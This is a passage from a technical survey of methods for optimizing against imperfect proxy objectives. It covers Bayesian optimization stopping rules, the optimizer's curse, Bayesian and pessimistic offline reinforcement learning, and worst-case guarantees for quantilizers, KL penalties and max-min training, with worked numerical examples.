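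*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) proposes stopping GP-UCB once an upper bound on the latest query's regret falls to ε. This guarantees that the query is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, assuming that the target is a random draw from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, that the noise is normally distributed, and that the probability of steep slopes has a known bound.

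The usual bound is very wide because it has to hold for all inputs and all queries at once. In one four-dimensional example, b is about 10 after 20 queries. Wang and colleagues observe that only the optimum needs such a large margin, because its location is unknown, while a much smaller one is enough for the queried input. At each test, they solve a small optimization problem to divide the permitted failure probability between the queried input and the optimum. With a standard deviation of 0.01 at the queried input, this lowers the bound from about 0.20 to 0.14.

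The bound remains cautious. Wang and colleagues compared several rules on functions drawn from a Gaussian process with six-dimensional inputs, a tolerance of 0.1 and a required success rate of 95%. The table gives the average number of queries and the share of 50 runs with regret within the tolerance:

| Rule | True kernel settings | Estimated kernel settings |
|---|---|---|
| Full budget | 512 queries, 100% | 512 queries, 100% |
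| Wang and colleagues | 483 queries, 100% | 124 queries, 72% |
| Gap between bounds | 40 queries, 100% | 10 queries, 18% |
| Wilson | 14 queries, 96% | 8 queries, 20% |

With the true settings, Wang and colleagues' rule used almost the whole budget, while Wilson's met the requirement with 14 queries. With estimated settings, no rule came close to 95%. The rule with the widest margins did best, but mainly because it searched longer. Eight or ten queries are far too few to estimate a length-scale reliably in six dimensions. Requiring a minimum number of queries, as Makarova and colleagues do with their 20 steps, would probably prevent some of these failures.

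### Expected improvement

Many optimizers query the input with the highest *expected improvement*. This is the average amount by which the value at an input would beat the best value found so far, counting zero whenever it would not. A simple termination rule is to stop when the highest expected improvement falls below a threshold.

Zhang and Chen connect expected improvement to regret in both directions. Expected improvement at an input is limited by the true improvement still available there, the error in the model's mean, and the model's uncertainty. If all three shrink to zero, the rule eventually stops. Conversely, if every true value lies within b standard deviations of the predicted mean, then when the rule stops, no input in the search region can beat the best one found by more than a fixed multiple of the threshold.

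For normal predictions, this multiple is about 17 for b = 2 and 280 for b = 3. It is large because an input with a low predicted mean can still be good if its true value is near the top of its interval. To limit remaining regret to 0.1 with b = 3, a developer would need a threshold of about 0.00035.

A tiny threshold does not help if the model is overconfident. In experiments with XGBoost, Makarova and colleagues also tried stopping when expected improvement fell below 10⁻¹⁶. If the model were correct, almost nothing would be left to gain at that point, but stopping there still lost 4.5% in test error compared with a full run. Either the model was badly overconfident, or the optimizer had failed to find the input with the highest expected improvement.

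If queries have a known cost in the same units as the target, the cost can serve as the threshold. In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose stopping when no untested input has an expected improvement above its own cost. This rule is part of the optimal strategy when the values at different inputs are independent, but Gaussian processes are useful because they model correlations between those values. For the general case, Xie and colleagues prove only that, with two standard ways of choosing queries, the expected sum of regret and query costs under the model is no higher than if the search had stopped after its first query. This holds because each query made before the rule stops the search has an expected improvement at least as large as its cost.

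### When the model is wrong

A wrong model can end the search too early or send queries to the wrong places. Wilson found the second problem with Hartmann-6, a standard test function with six inputs. In a third of the runs, the model overestimated the function's smoothness and the search settled in a local minimum of −3.20 instead of the global minimum of −3.32. These runs never found a point within the tolerance of 0.1, so stopping later would not have helped. Wilson recommends priors that favour short length-scales and large variances, or averaging over several plausible kernel settings. A large fixed budget can end the search if a poor model would otherwise keep it running forever.

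Bogunovic and Krause study what can be guaranteed when no kernel setting makes the model exactly right. They assume that the target differs by at most ε, at every input, from some function that the model can represent and whose complexity has a known limit B. Their first algorithm is GP-UCB with a wider interval. After t queries, it adds

ε √(t/λ) × σ(x)

to the usual margin. The square root of t appears because the misfits at all the queried inputs might push the predicted mean in the same direction.

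The average regret per query is then at most of order

(B√γ + γ)/√T + ε√γ

leaving out the dependence on the failure probability. For a smooth kernel, the first term shrinks as T grows. The second does not. With ε = 0.01 and an information gain of 25, it is about 0.05, ignoring constants. As queries accumulate, the standard deviations shrink, but the added margin grows at the same rate, so the widened intervals need not shrink to zero. A termination rule that uses them may never reach a tolerance below this level. With ordinary intervals it would reach the tolerance, but the intervals would no longer justify stopping.

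Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose the target is zero everywhere except at a single point, where it equals ε. The zero function is within ε of the target and easy to represent, but no algorithm can be expected to find that point among infinitely many others. Every algorithm therefore loses ε on each query.

The wider interval requires knowing ε, which a designer rarely does. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not need ε. It works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. Within a phase, it queries the remaining input with the largest standard deviation. At the end of the phase, it discards every input whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound and starts afresh with the rest. It can discard the best input because the intervals may be wrong, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that one nearly as good always survives. The regret bound is the same as before, apart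 from logarithmic factors.

### What more queries cannot repair

In the running example of 1,000 options, the proxy gives the top option a score of 1.000, but its true value is −9. An optimizer that can query the true objective finds this with one query and moves on to the next option, worth 0.999. An offline learner can't make that query, so it needs a margin instead.

Now suppose queries return only the proxy score, so every query of the top option returns 1.000. The surrogate's uncertainty about that option disappears, the remaining regret on the target falls to zero, and every rule that tests for remaining regret allows the search to stop. The surrogate then models the target perfectly, but the chosen option is still worth −9. More queries bring the surrogate closer to the target but give no information about the gap between the target and the true objective.

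Even ordinary sampling error can behave like such a gap. If a developer uses the same cross-validation split for every query, a setting that happens to suit that split looks good each time. Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new split for each query slightly increased overoptimization overall, but clearly reduced it when the target was a common accuracy measure (ROC AUC) on a single held-out set.

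Splitting the data again cannot reveal a bias that all the data share. Suppose a hospital tunes a diagnostic model on adults' records but will use it on children. Every split contains only adults, so the standard error from cross-validation may be tiny even if the model does badly on children. The cross-validation rule would then set its threshold too low and continue a search that no longer helps. The hospital needs results for children to detect the problem. Whether to collect them before choosing a model depends on the value of that information.

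## Averaging over beliefs about the true objective

To judge whether more data is worth its cost, a designer needs to know how likely each possible result is. Bayesian decision theory requires the designer to state these probabilities. The designer starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible true objectives, and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to get a *posterior*. The rule is then to choose the policy π with the highest average value:

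Σ P(objective i given the data) × (value of π under objective i)

In a single choice among options, this means taking the option with the highest *posterior mean*, its average value under the posterior. Uncertainty carries no penalty, so an option equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 ranks the same as one certain to be worth 0.

In the running example of 1,000 options, suppose the designer knows that the proxy overrates exactly one option by 10, and thinks it equally likely to be any of them. Every posterior mean is then the proxy score minus 0.01, so the designer takes the top option and expects 0.99. The best quantilizer has an expected value of only 0.92, but that value is at least 0.86 whichever option is overrated, while the top option could be worth −9. If the designer instead thinks there is a 1% chance that the top option is the overrated one, its posterior mean drops to 0.90 and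 the designer takes the second option.

### The optimizer's curse

Picking the option with the highest estimate favors options that were overestimated, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average even when each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) illustrate this in *The Optimizer's Curse* with three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average.

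The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better, because errors then affect the choice less often. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the figure for average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart, and from 0.05 to 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart.

Their remedy is to rank options by posterior means instead of raw estimates. Suppose true values also vary between options, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half the variance of the estimates then comes from error, so each option's posterior mean is half its estimate. The highest of three estimates now averages 1.20, and that option's posterior mean and true value both average 0.60.

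The bias disappears because the posterior mean already accounts for all the data the designer uses to choose an option, so the choice adds no information about that option's value. Given the data, the chosen option's expected true value is its posterior mean, however many options the designer compared. With 1,000 options, the highest estimate averages 4.58, while that option's posterior mean and true value both average 2.29. Considering more options can only raise the highest posterior mean, so a designer with correct posterior means needs no separate limit on optimization pressure.

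A wrong prior brings the bias back. If the designer assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the posterior means are 80% of the estimates. The designer then expects 3.67 from the best of 1,000 options and still gets 2.29. In this case the designer could detect the mistake from the data, because the estimates would vary much less than the prior implies. A *hierarchical* model uses this variation to estimate the spread of true values from the whole set of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis.

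### What the prior does

When all the estimates are equally noisy, halving them leaves the ranking unchanged. The prior affects the choice when some options have much less data than others. Take the earlier case of option A, with 600 successes in 1,000 trials, and option B, with 5 in 5. Lower confidence bounds favour A because B's margin is so wide. For a Bayesian, the answer depends on the prior. If the prior is worth a successes and a failures, the posterior mean is

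(successes + a) / (trials + 2a)

| Prior | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = 1) | 0.600 | 0.857 | B |
| a = 10 | 0.598 | 0.600 | B, barely |
| a = 50 | 0.591 | 0.524 | A |

With a = 50, the designer believes in advance that about 95% of success rates lie between 0.40 and 0.60. This belief would be reasonable if records of similar treatments showed such a range. Five successes are weak evidence against it.

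The prior thus replaces the margin used elsewhere, but it pulls estimates for thinly tested options towards an ordinary value instead of a low one. Under all three priors, an untested option has a posterior mean of 0.5. If A had succeeded only 450 times in 1,000, a Bayesian would choose the untested option, while a pessimist would keep A. If doctors avoided the untested drug because they expected it to fail, the designer should lower its prior mean.

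The choice of prior matters more as the search widens. In the earlier case of 100 options with true success rates of 0.5 and five trials each, at least one option is very likely to have a perfect record. A designer with a uniform prior would choose that option, expecting a success rate of 0.86 but getting 0.50, while A would have given about 0.60. The designer with a = 50 would choose A.

### When a Bayesian stops

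When the posterior means are correct, the reason to stop searching is that scoring more options uses resources. Suppose again that true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and that scoring each option uses resources worth 0.001 in the same units. The best rule is to stop at the first option whose posterior mean exceeds 1.85, which takes about 220 options on average. When the highest posterior mean so far is 1.85, scoring another option would raise it by an average of 0.001, which equals the value of the resources used.

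The same comparison applies to labels and experiments. The *value of information* is

(average highest posterior mean after seeing the result) − (highest posterior mean now)

The expected value of a check, before its cost, is never negative, because the designer can always ignore the result. In the running example, where the overrated option could be any of the 1,000, checking the true value of the top option before choosing is worth about 0.01, because it removes a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10. The designer should run the check if it costs less than that. Bayesian optimization can apply the same idea one query at a time, by stopping when no query has an expected improvement above its cost.

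Looking only one step ahead can end the search too early. Under the uniform prior, one more trial of B is worth nothing because it cannot change the choice between A and B. Even a failure would lower B's posterior mean only to 0.75. But a batch of 20 trials is worth about 0.002 successes per future patient, because it would sometimes show that B is worse than A. If the clinic expects 10,000 patients, that is about 21 extra successes, which it can weigh against the cost of the trials.

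### Offline reinforcement learning without pessimism

In a sequential problem, the learner keeps a posterior over models of the environment and looks for the policy with the highest average return across them. The best policy usually uses memory, because what happens while it runs gives further evidence about which model is right.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit in a game with two arms and 100 rounds. One arm succeeds half the time, and the logs contain no trials of the other. A learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always picks the familiar arm. The Bayesian learner tries the unseen arm briefly and keeps it if it does well. Suppose every success rate for the unseen arm is equally likely. A crude version of this policy, which tries the arm ten times and keeps it after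 six or more successes, averages about 60 successes, compared with 50 for always picking the familiar arm. If the unseen arm never succeeds, the crude policy averages five fewer successes than the familiar arm.

Ni, Derman and colleagues built *NEUBAY* to apply the idea to simulated robots. It trains an ensemble of 100 neural networks on the logs and treats them as samples from the posterior. The policy then learns in simulated episodes, each run by a single network. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, *PSPO*, which uses ten networks and changes their weights during training. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last column gives the best competing method in each paper's comparison (for Adroit and AntMaze, the best that also learns a model of the environment).

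| Benchmark | Datasets | Bayesian method | Score | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | NEUBAY | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | NEUBAY | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (object manipulation) | 6 | NEUBAY | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (navigation) | 6 | NEUBAY | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| D4RL locomotion, larger set | 18 | PSPO | 91.2 | 88.2 |

NEUBAY was behind on every average, but its results depended on the data much as the two-armed game suggests. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 from middling policies with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

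PSPO scored highest on 13 of its 18 datasets. Lin, Zhang and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029 for its advantage over the best competitor, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. They did not compare PSPO with VIPO, the pessimistic method that beat NEUBAY on D4RL. On the 12 datasets that both papers use, PSPO averages 84.0 and VIPO 83.6. The evidence so far suggests that averaging can match pessimism on these benchmarks, but does not show that it is generally better.

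### What still protects these methods

Neither method relies on averaging alone. A learner that simulates H steps ahead estimates an action's value as the simulated rewards plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state, where γ is the discount factor. The estimate of the final state's value is the part most prone to overestimation. Pessimistic methods typically simulate a few steps and penalize uncertain actions. NEUBAY instead simulates far ahead, which gives that estimate little weight. With γ = 0.99, for example, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250.

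Model errors build up over long simulations, so NEUBAY halts a simulated episode when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the logs. It also normalizes the networks' internal features, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of simulations ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

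When Ni, Derman and colleagues used a stricter threshold, halting episodes at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the logs, the average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 because the shorter simulations relied on inflated final values.

They also tried adding an uncertainty penalty. A mild penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged at 80.4, while the strongest lowered it to 57.4. But on one narrow dataset from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best strength differed between datasets, so a designer who cannot test policies would struggle to choose it.

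PSPO drops the uncertainty penalty but keeps a KL penalty towards the policy that produced the logs, much as in RLHF. It also limits how far the policy can change in each update. Removing the KL penalty lowered PSPO's scores by 5% to 79%. The method therefore still depends on limiting optimization pressure, although Lin, Zhang and colleagues call it "pessimism-free".

PSPO's weights also differ from an ordinary posterior. A network's weight is proportional to e^(−β × inconsistency), where the inconsistency is the mean squared gap between the current value estimates and the values that the network's predictions imply. A network can therefore gain weight by agreeing with a mistaken value estimate. During training, PSPO consistently predicted higher returns than the actual ones. Correct posterior means would not be too high on average, although Lin, Zhang and colleagues present the high predictions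 as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism.

### Predicting regret from the logs

Ni, Derman and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the true environment. This is common in offline reinforcement learning research, but a hospital could not do it safely. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to choose settings and predict performance from the logs alone. Their method, *SOReL*, relies on the *posterior information loss* I. This is the average KL divergence between the true environment and a model drawn from the posterior, over the states and actions that a policy would visit. They prove that

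regret ≤ 2M √(1 − e^(−I/(1 − γ)))

where M is the largest possible regret and I is taken for the policy that makes it highest. With γ = 0.99, the bound is below M only if I is less than about 0.003. Under standard regularity conditions, I shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number N of logged transitions grows, so regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

The learner cannot compute I directly because the true environment is unknown. For models with normally distributed predictions, I is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance between models, both scaled by the noise. SOReL estimates both terms from the logs and the ensemble. A squared error much larger than the variance means the posterior is too narrow. If both terms are small and similar in size, Fellows and colleagues consider the predictions reliable. They would deploy a policy once its predicted return is also high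 enough and varies little between simulations.

In tests on two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Hopper, SOReL's predicted returns were off by 120 and 70 on average, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard way to estimate a policy's value from logs. The Half-Cheetah figures exclude small datasets on which the diagnostic had already indicated a mismatch.

The conditions were favourable because Fellows and colleagues had collected the data to cover a wide range of behaviour. The bound depends on errors in the states the policy visits, but the learner can measure squared error only in states the logs cover. Fellows and colleagues accept that policies need regularization or a pessimistic prior when coverage is thin, and they expect the models to disagree more there, which would alert the designer.

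### Confident errors on unfamiliar options

The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that this warning may never come. A small ensemble can miss a possibility. If the correct posterior gives a 5% probability to models in which an action is disastrous, five independent draws miss all of them 77% of the time, while 100 draws miss them all 0.6% of the time. Reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 networks to five lowered its average D4RL score from 80.1 to 65.9. In PSPO, the weights often concentrated on a few networks. On the Half-Cheetah datasets that Lin, Zhang and colleagues examined, the ten networks were only as diverse as one or two equally weighted ones.

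A larger ensemble does not help if all the networks make the same mistake. NEUBAY would then continue a simulated episode that it should stop, and SOReL would report low variance. Estimates of the value of information also become unreliable. For example, a designer who is wrongly certain that option B succeeds 86% of the time would see no value in testing it.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore keeps some pessimism within a Bayesian method. For each action, it takes the k models that predict the lowest future value q and weights them in proportion to e^(−q/λ). Suppose four models predict values of 10, 8, 6 and 2. The plain average is 6.5 and the worst case is 2. With k = 2 and λ = 2, the action's value is about 2.5. Raising k or λ moves the result towards the plain average. The method gives some protection,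 but only if at least one model predicts the danger.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, defend the Bayesian approach for systems that keep learning after deployment. They acknowledge that ensembles are imperfect and that estimating uncertainty better remains an open problem. But they argue that strong pessimism also has a drawback, because a system that almost never tries an unfamiliar action may never discover that the action is good. A Bayesian policy tries such an action when the expected benefit of learning about it exceeds the expected loss, and can change course if the result is bad. They also accept that moderate pessimism may be necessary, and Ni, Derman and colleagues likewise suggest adding uncertainty penalties back for safety-critical uses.

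This defence works only if the system can observe its mistakes and recover from them. Both conditions hold in the two-armed game, where the payouts are the true objective and ten bad rounds lose little. But a patient may not recover from a bad dose, and if a language model receives only the reward model's score after each response, further experience will reinforce the responses that the reward model overrates.

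## What each rule guarantees in the worst case

A designer who doesn't trust any probability distribution over the true objective may still know which objectives are possible. The designer can then aim for a policy that does acceptably under all of them, however unlikely. Most of the rules in earlier sections achieve this if the proxy's error stays within some limit, and they differ mainly in which limit they assume.

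### Maximin and minimax regret

A maximin policy has the highest worst-case value, while a *minimax regret* policy has the lowest worst-case regret, meaning how far its value can fall short of what the best policy for the true objective would achieve.

The two criteria can lead to different choices even when there are only two options. Option A from earlier had 600 successes in 1,000 trials, and option B had 5 in 5. If the 95% margins hold, A's true success rate is between 0.557 and 0.643, and B's is between 0.393 and 1.

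| Choice | Worst value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.557 | 0.443 |
| B | 0.393 | 0.250 |
| B with probability 0.64, otherwise A | 0.452 | 0.160 |

Maximin picks A because B's success rate could be as low as 0.393. Minimax regret ranks B above A because rejecting B could lead to a regret of 0.443, while choosing it leads to at most 0.250. Randomizing between them lowers the worst-case regret further. Maximin uses only the lower bounds, but minimax regret also needs upper bounds, which are hard to justify for options that nobody has tested.

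Maximin has a different weakness: it can't distinguish between policies that all have the same worst-case value, as happens when some possible case makes every policy do equally badly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner of most training mazes, so a mouse that simply went to the corner usually scored well. To prevent this, a second algorithm chose mazes for training. When it selected for low scores, about 80% of the mazes it collected were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting policies failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

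An impossible maze has zero regret, so an algorithm that selects for high regret skips it and picks solvable mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal on any mixture of the mazes. Maximizing the average score does not guarantee this, because if mazes with the cheese outside the corner make up no more than a fraction ε of training, a policy can ignore the cheese and still be within ε of the best average. In experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though some of their policies still went to the corner.

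The theorem assumes that the designer can compute the true reward in every maze and that the policy can see which maze it is in, so zero regret is achievable. A designer with only a proxy cannot always achieve that. In the example with options A and B, every choice has a worst-case regret of at least 0.160. Most guarantees for imperfect proxies therefore come from maximin policies, although researchers often state them as regret against a comparison policy.

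### Each limit on the error has its own best rule

To find a policy's worst value, the designer takes its average score and subtracts the largest average error that the limit allows. The table gives this deduction for four kinds of limit, with the rule that maximizes what is left:

| Limit on the error | Rule with the best guarantee | Deduction from the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Error on each option at most its own margin | Highest lower confidence bound | Average margin under π |
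| Average absolute error at most k | Quantilizer | k × largest ratio |
| Mean squared error at most ε | Linear reweighting above a cutoff | √(ε × coverage coefficient) |
| Average of e^(error/β) at most 1 | Exponential reweighting (the KL solution) | β × KL divergence |

The averages in the left-hand column are under the reference distribution ρ.

The squared-error case has a short proof. Choose the cutoff t so that lowering every score above t to t would use up exactly the permitted squared error:

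Σ ρ(x) max(0, s(x) − t)² = ε

The true objective could be the lowered scores. In that case no option is worth more than t, so no policy can guarantee more than t.

Linear reweighting achieves this limit. Let b be the average of max(0, s(x) − t) under ρ, and make each option

w(x) = max(0, s(x) − t) / b

times as likely as under the reference distribution. These ratios average 1, as they must. The coverage coefficient is the average of w², which is ε/b², so the deduction √(ε × coverage coefficient) is ε/b. The average score under the policy is t + ε/b. Subtracting the deduction leaves exactly t.

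In the running example of 1,000 options, a root mean square error of 0.05 means ε = 0.0025 and gives a cutoff of 0.805. The policy draws from the top 196 options, and the top one becomes about ten times as likely as before. In the worst case, the proxy overrates each of these options by exactly its excess over 0.805, so each is actually worth 0.805.

The same argument gives the quantilizer's guarantee when the limit is on the average absolute error. An average error of 0.01 is just enough to lower the top scores to 0.859, and drawing from the top 141 options guarantees that same value.

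*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit on the proxy's error that matches a KL penalty. Under this limit, any policy's true value is at least its average proxy score minus β times its KL divergence. The worst error for option x is β ln(π(x)/ρ(x)). For the KL solution, this error makes every option worth β ln Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the running example with β = 0.1, β ln Z is 0.77. The paper extends the result to a family of other divergences, each with its own set of permitted errors.

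The exponential limit is demanding because it does not allow the proxy to overrate options on average, so any overestimate must come with underestimates elsewhere. It also keeps overestimates of rare options small. For an option with a reference probability of one in a million, an average absolute error of 0.01 permits an overestimate of 10,000, and a root mean square error of 0.05 permits one of 50, but the exponential limit with β = 0.1 permits only 1.4.

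If the proxy breaks the limit, the guarantee falls by β ln(average of e^(error/β)). Suppose the proxy overrates the top option by 10 and scores the rest correctly. With β = 0.1, the guarantee drops by 9.3, to about −8.5. The KL solution's true value is still 0.80, because it takes the top option only 1% of the time. A KL penalty can therefore protect against errors that its matching guarantee doesn't cover.

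A limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward leads to a geometric rule. Karwowski and colleagues used it to choose a stopping point on a training path, but they also describe the policy with the best worst case overall. It maximizes the proxy reward minus

tan θ × (size of the proxy) × (sideways distance)

The last factor measures how far the policy's visit frequencies lie to the side of the proxy's direction. Steepest ascent turns further from that direction each time it meets a new face of the polytope, so stopping early has a similar effect to this penalty.

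### The rules compared on 1,000 options

The next table gives the highest true value each rule can guarantee in the running example, and the setting that achieves it. The two columns of guarantees are for proxies of different quality, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Rule | Average absolute error 0.01 | Root mean square error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 0.859 (top 141) | 0.797 (top 136) |
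| Linear reweighting | 0.837 (top 245) | 0.805 (top 196) |
| Best-of-N | 0.811 (N = 9) | 0.799 (N = 14) |
| KL solution | 0.801 (β = 0.10) | 0.797 (β = 0.068) |
| Reference distribution | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Always the top option | −9 | −0.58 |

The ranking of the rules depends on where the error does the most damage. With a limit on the average absolute error, the worst case puts all the error on the option whose probability has risen most. The quantilizer raises the probability of every option it uses by the same factor, about 7. The KL solution makes its top option about 10 times as likely, so its worst case is worse than the quantilizer's.

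A limit on squared error allows less total error when the error is concentrated. Putting it all on one option would overrate that option by 1.58, but a quantilizer that draws from 136 options would lose only 0.012 on average. Spreading it evenly over the 136 options would raise that average loss to 0.136. A moderate peak at the top of the ranking is therefore less dangerous under this limit, and rules that favour the highest scores do slightly better.

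Under the squared-error limit, the worst-case guarantees of the four tuned rules differ by less than 0.01. The guarantee depends far more on how hard the designer optimizes than on which rule they use. For example, raising N from 14 to 100 lowers the best-of-N guarantee from 0.799 to about 0.64.

### The limit for any method

No rule can avoid all loss in the worst case. Suppose the proxy scores two groups of 100 options at 0.8 and the other 800 options at 0.5. One of the two groups of 100 is worth 0.112 more than its score and the other 0.112 less, but the designer can't tell which is which. The root mean square error across all 1,000 options is 0.05. Any rule will choose at least one of these two groups no more than half the time. If that is the better group, the rule loses at least 0.112 compared with a policy that draws only from that group, which has a coverage coefficient of 10.

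Huang and colleagues show that, for any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference policy permits, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least ¼ √(Cε), where ε is the mean squared error. With C = 16 and a root mean square error of 0.05, this lower bound is 0.05. The chi-squared penalty, with the best β, has a regret of at most 2√(Cε), so no other rule can improve on its worst case by more than a factor of eight. To halve the lower bound, the designer has to cut the mean squared error to a quarter or settle for measuring regret against policies closer to the reference.

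A low error on test data can still be enough for safety, but the rarer each option is, the lower the error must be. With 1,000 equally likely options, always taking the top-scoring one loses at most about 45 times the root mean square error. An error of 0.002 limits the loss to 0.09, while an error of 0.05 gives no useful limit. With a million options, the factor is about 1,400. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning. A sufficiently low test error guarantees low worst-case regret, but a fixed test error does not rule out large regret.

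If the error can be arbitrarily large on options that the reference distribution never produces, a maximin policy never uses them, even if the proxy rates them far above everything else. To justify using them, the designer needs a further assumption, such as a limit on how bad any outcome can be. If no outcome is worse than −1,000, a policy that spends 0.001% of its time on unseen options risks losing about 0.01 on average.

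### Max-min training with correlated proxies

Liu and colleagues apply maximin to the assumption that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. The penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues starts from the same assumption but gives a looser bound. The exact worst case, with both gains relative to the reference policy and in standard deviations, is

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

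The true reward is the sum of a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures the total shift away from the reference policy. The part of that shift that follows the proxy produces the proxy gain. Only the rest of the shift can affect the remainder, so the formula subtracts the square of the proxy gain from χ².

In the running example with r = 0.9, drawing from the top 500 options guarantees a true gain of 0.56 standard deviations, up from 0.48 under the older bound. For the top 100, the guarantee rises only from 0.28 to 0.29. The best policy for this limit again weights options linearly above a cutoff. It uses about half of the options and guarantees a gain of 0.79.

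For larger problems, Liu and colleagues train a policy to maximize the bound. They compare this method with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and in a gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes. The table shows results for the r they selected in each environment and the corresponding penalty coefficient. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations and leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

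| Environment (r) | True reward: reference | True reward: penalty | True reward: max-min | Worst case: penalty | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −1,004 | −689 | −750 | −51,300 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −12.0 | −11.5 | −11.0 | −292,000 | −63 |
| Glucose, thousands (0.9) | −79.7 | −50.9 | −48.2 | −255 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | 6.0 | 0.2 | 8.2 | −9.2 | −1.4 |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case, and its true reward was higher than the penalty's in three of the four environments. The comparison puts the penalty at a disadvantage, though, because the corresponding coefficients covered only a narrow range. With a coefficient chosen using the true reward, the penalty reached 9.1 in the tomato gridworld. It also did slightly better than max-min training in RLHF, scoring 16.5 against 16.3, while the reference policy scored 16.0.

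The reference policy scores exactly zero on this scale, whatever the true reward. Every trained policy in the table has a negative worst case, so keeping the reference policy would have given a better guarantee in all four environments. Training therefore did not find the maximin policy. Max-min training made the possible losses much smaller, but it did not guarantee any improvement.

Performance also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r in each of four environments, and the trained policy beat the reference on true reward in only 13 of 36 cases. With r = 0.1, it did worse than the reference in every environment. A low r allows so many possible rewards that training guards against implausible ones, while a high r makes training rely too much on the proxy. Choosing the r with the best worst-case return would have produced a policy that beat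 the reference in all four environments, and making that choice does not require knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues also suggest minimizing the worst regret over the possible values of r, but they have not tested this.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out some implausible rewards. In the pandemic simulator, where these features include infections and the strictness of restrictions, the variant had the best true reward, at −9.9. It also shows the designer which feature weights would hurt the policy most. Its advantage shrank when the evaluation used features that were missing during training.

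### What caution costs

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they give up value to guard against errors that may not exist, as the angle rule did when it stopped training too early.

In the running example, drawing from the top 141 options gives up 0.07 if the proxy is accurate. Suppose the only possible error is that the proxy overrates the top option by 10. Drawing from the top 141 then has a higher expected value than choosing the top option only if the probability of that error exceeds about 0.7%. If the possible overestimate is 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.007%.

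Irreversible losses strengthen the case for caution. Suppose the top option fails in 0.5% of uses and each failure loses 10. Always choosing it yields an average of 0.95 per use, which is more than the quantilizer's 0.93. Now suppose a failure instead ends a programme that would otherwise continue for 1,000 uses. Always choosing the top option then yields an average total of about 198, while the quantilizer yields about 914.

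This alone does not show that designers should ignore probabilities, because a Bayesian who counts the lost future as part of the loss would also avoid the top option. The better argument for maximin is that the decision can depend on probabilities too small for anyone to estimate. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of a failure is below 0.007%, a designer would need more than 40,000 trials without a failure. When losses are irreversible, such trials may be unacceptable, and a failure would correct the estimate only after the loss had occurred.

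A worst-case rule also depends on an unproven number. A designer who cannot justify a prior may not be able to justify an average error of 0.01 or a correlation of 0.9 either. Assuming too much error gives up value unnecessarily, and assuming too little invalidates the guarantee. Worst-case rules are easier to defend when the designer can measure the error under the reference distribution and the reference policy is itself acceptable, since staying close to a policy that already causes serious harm is not cautious.

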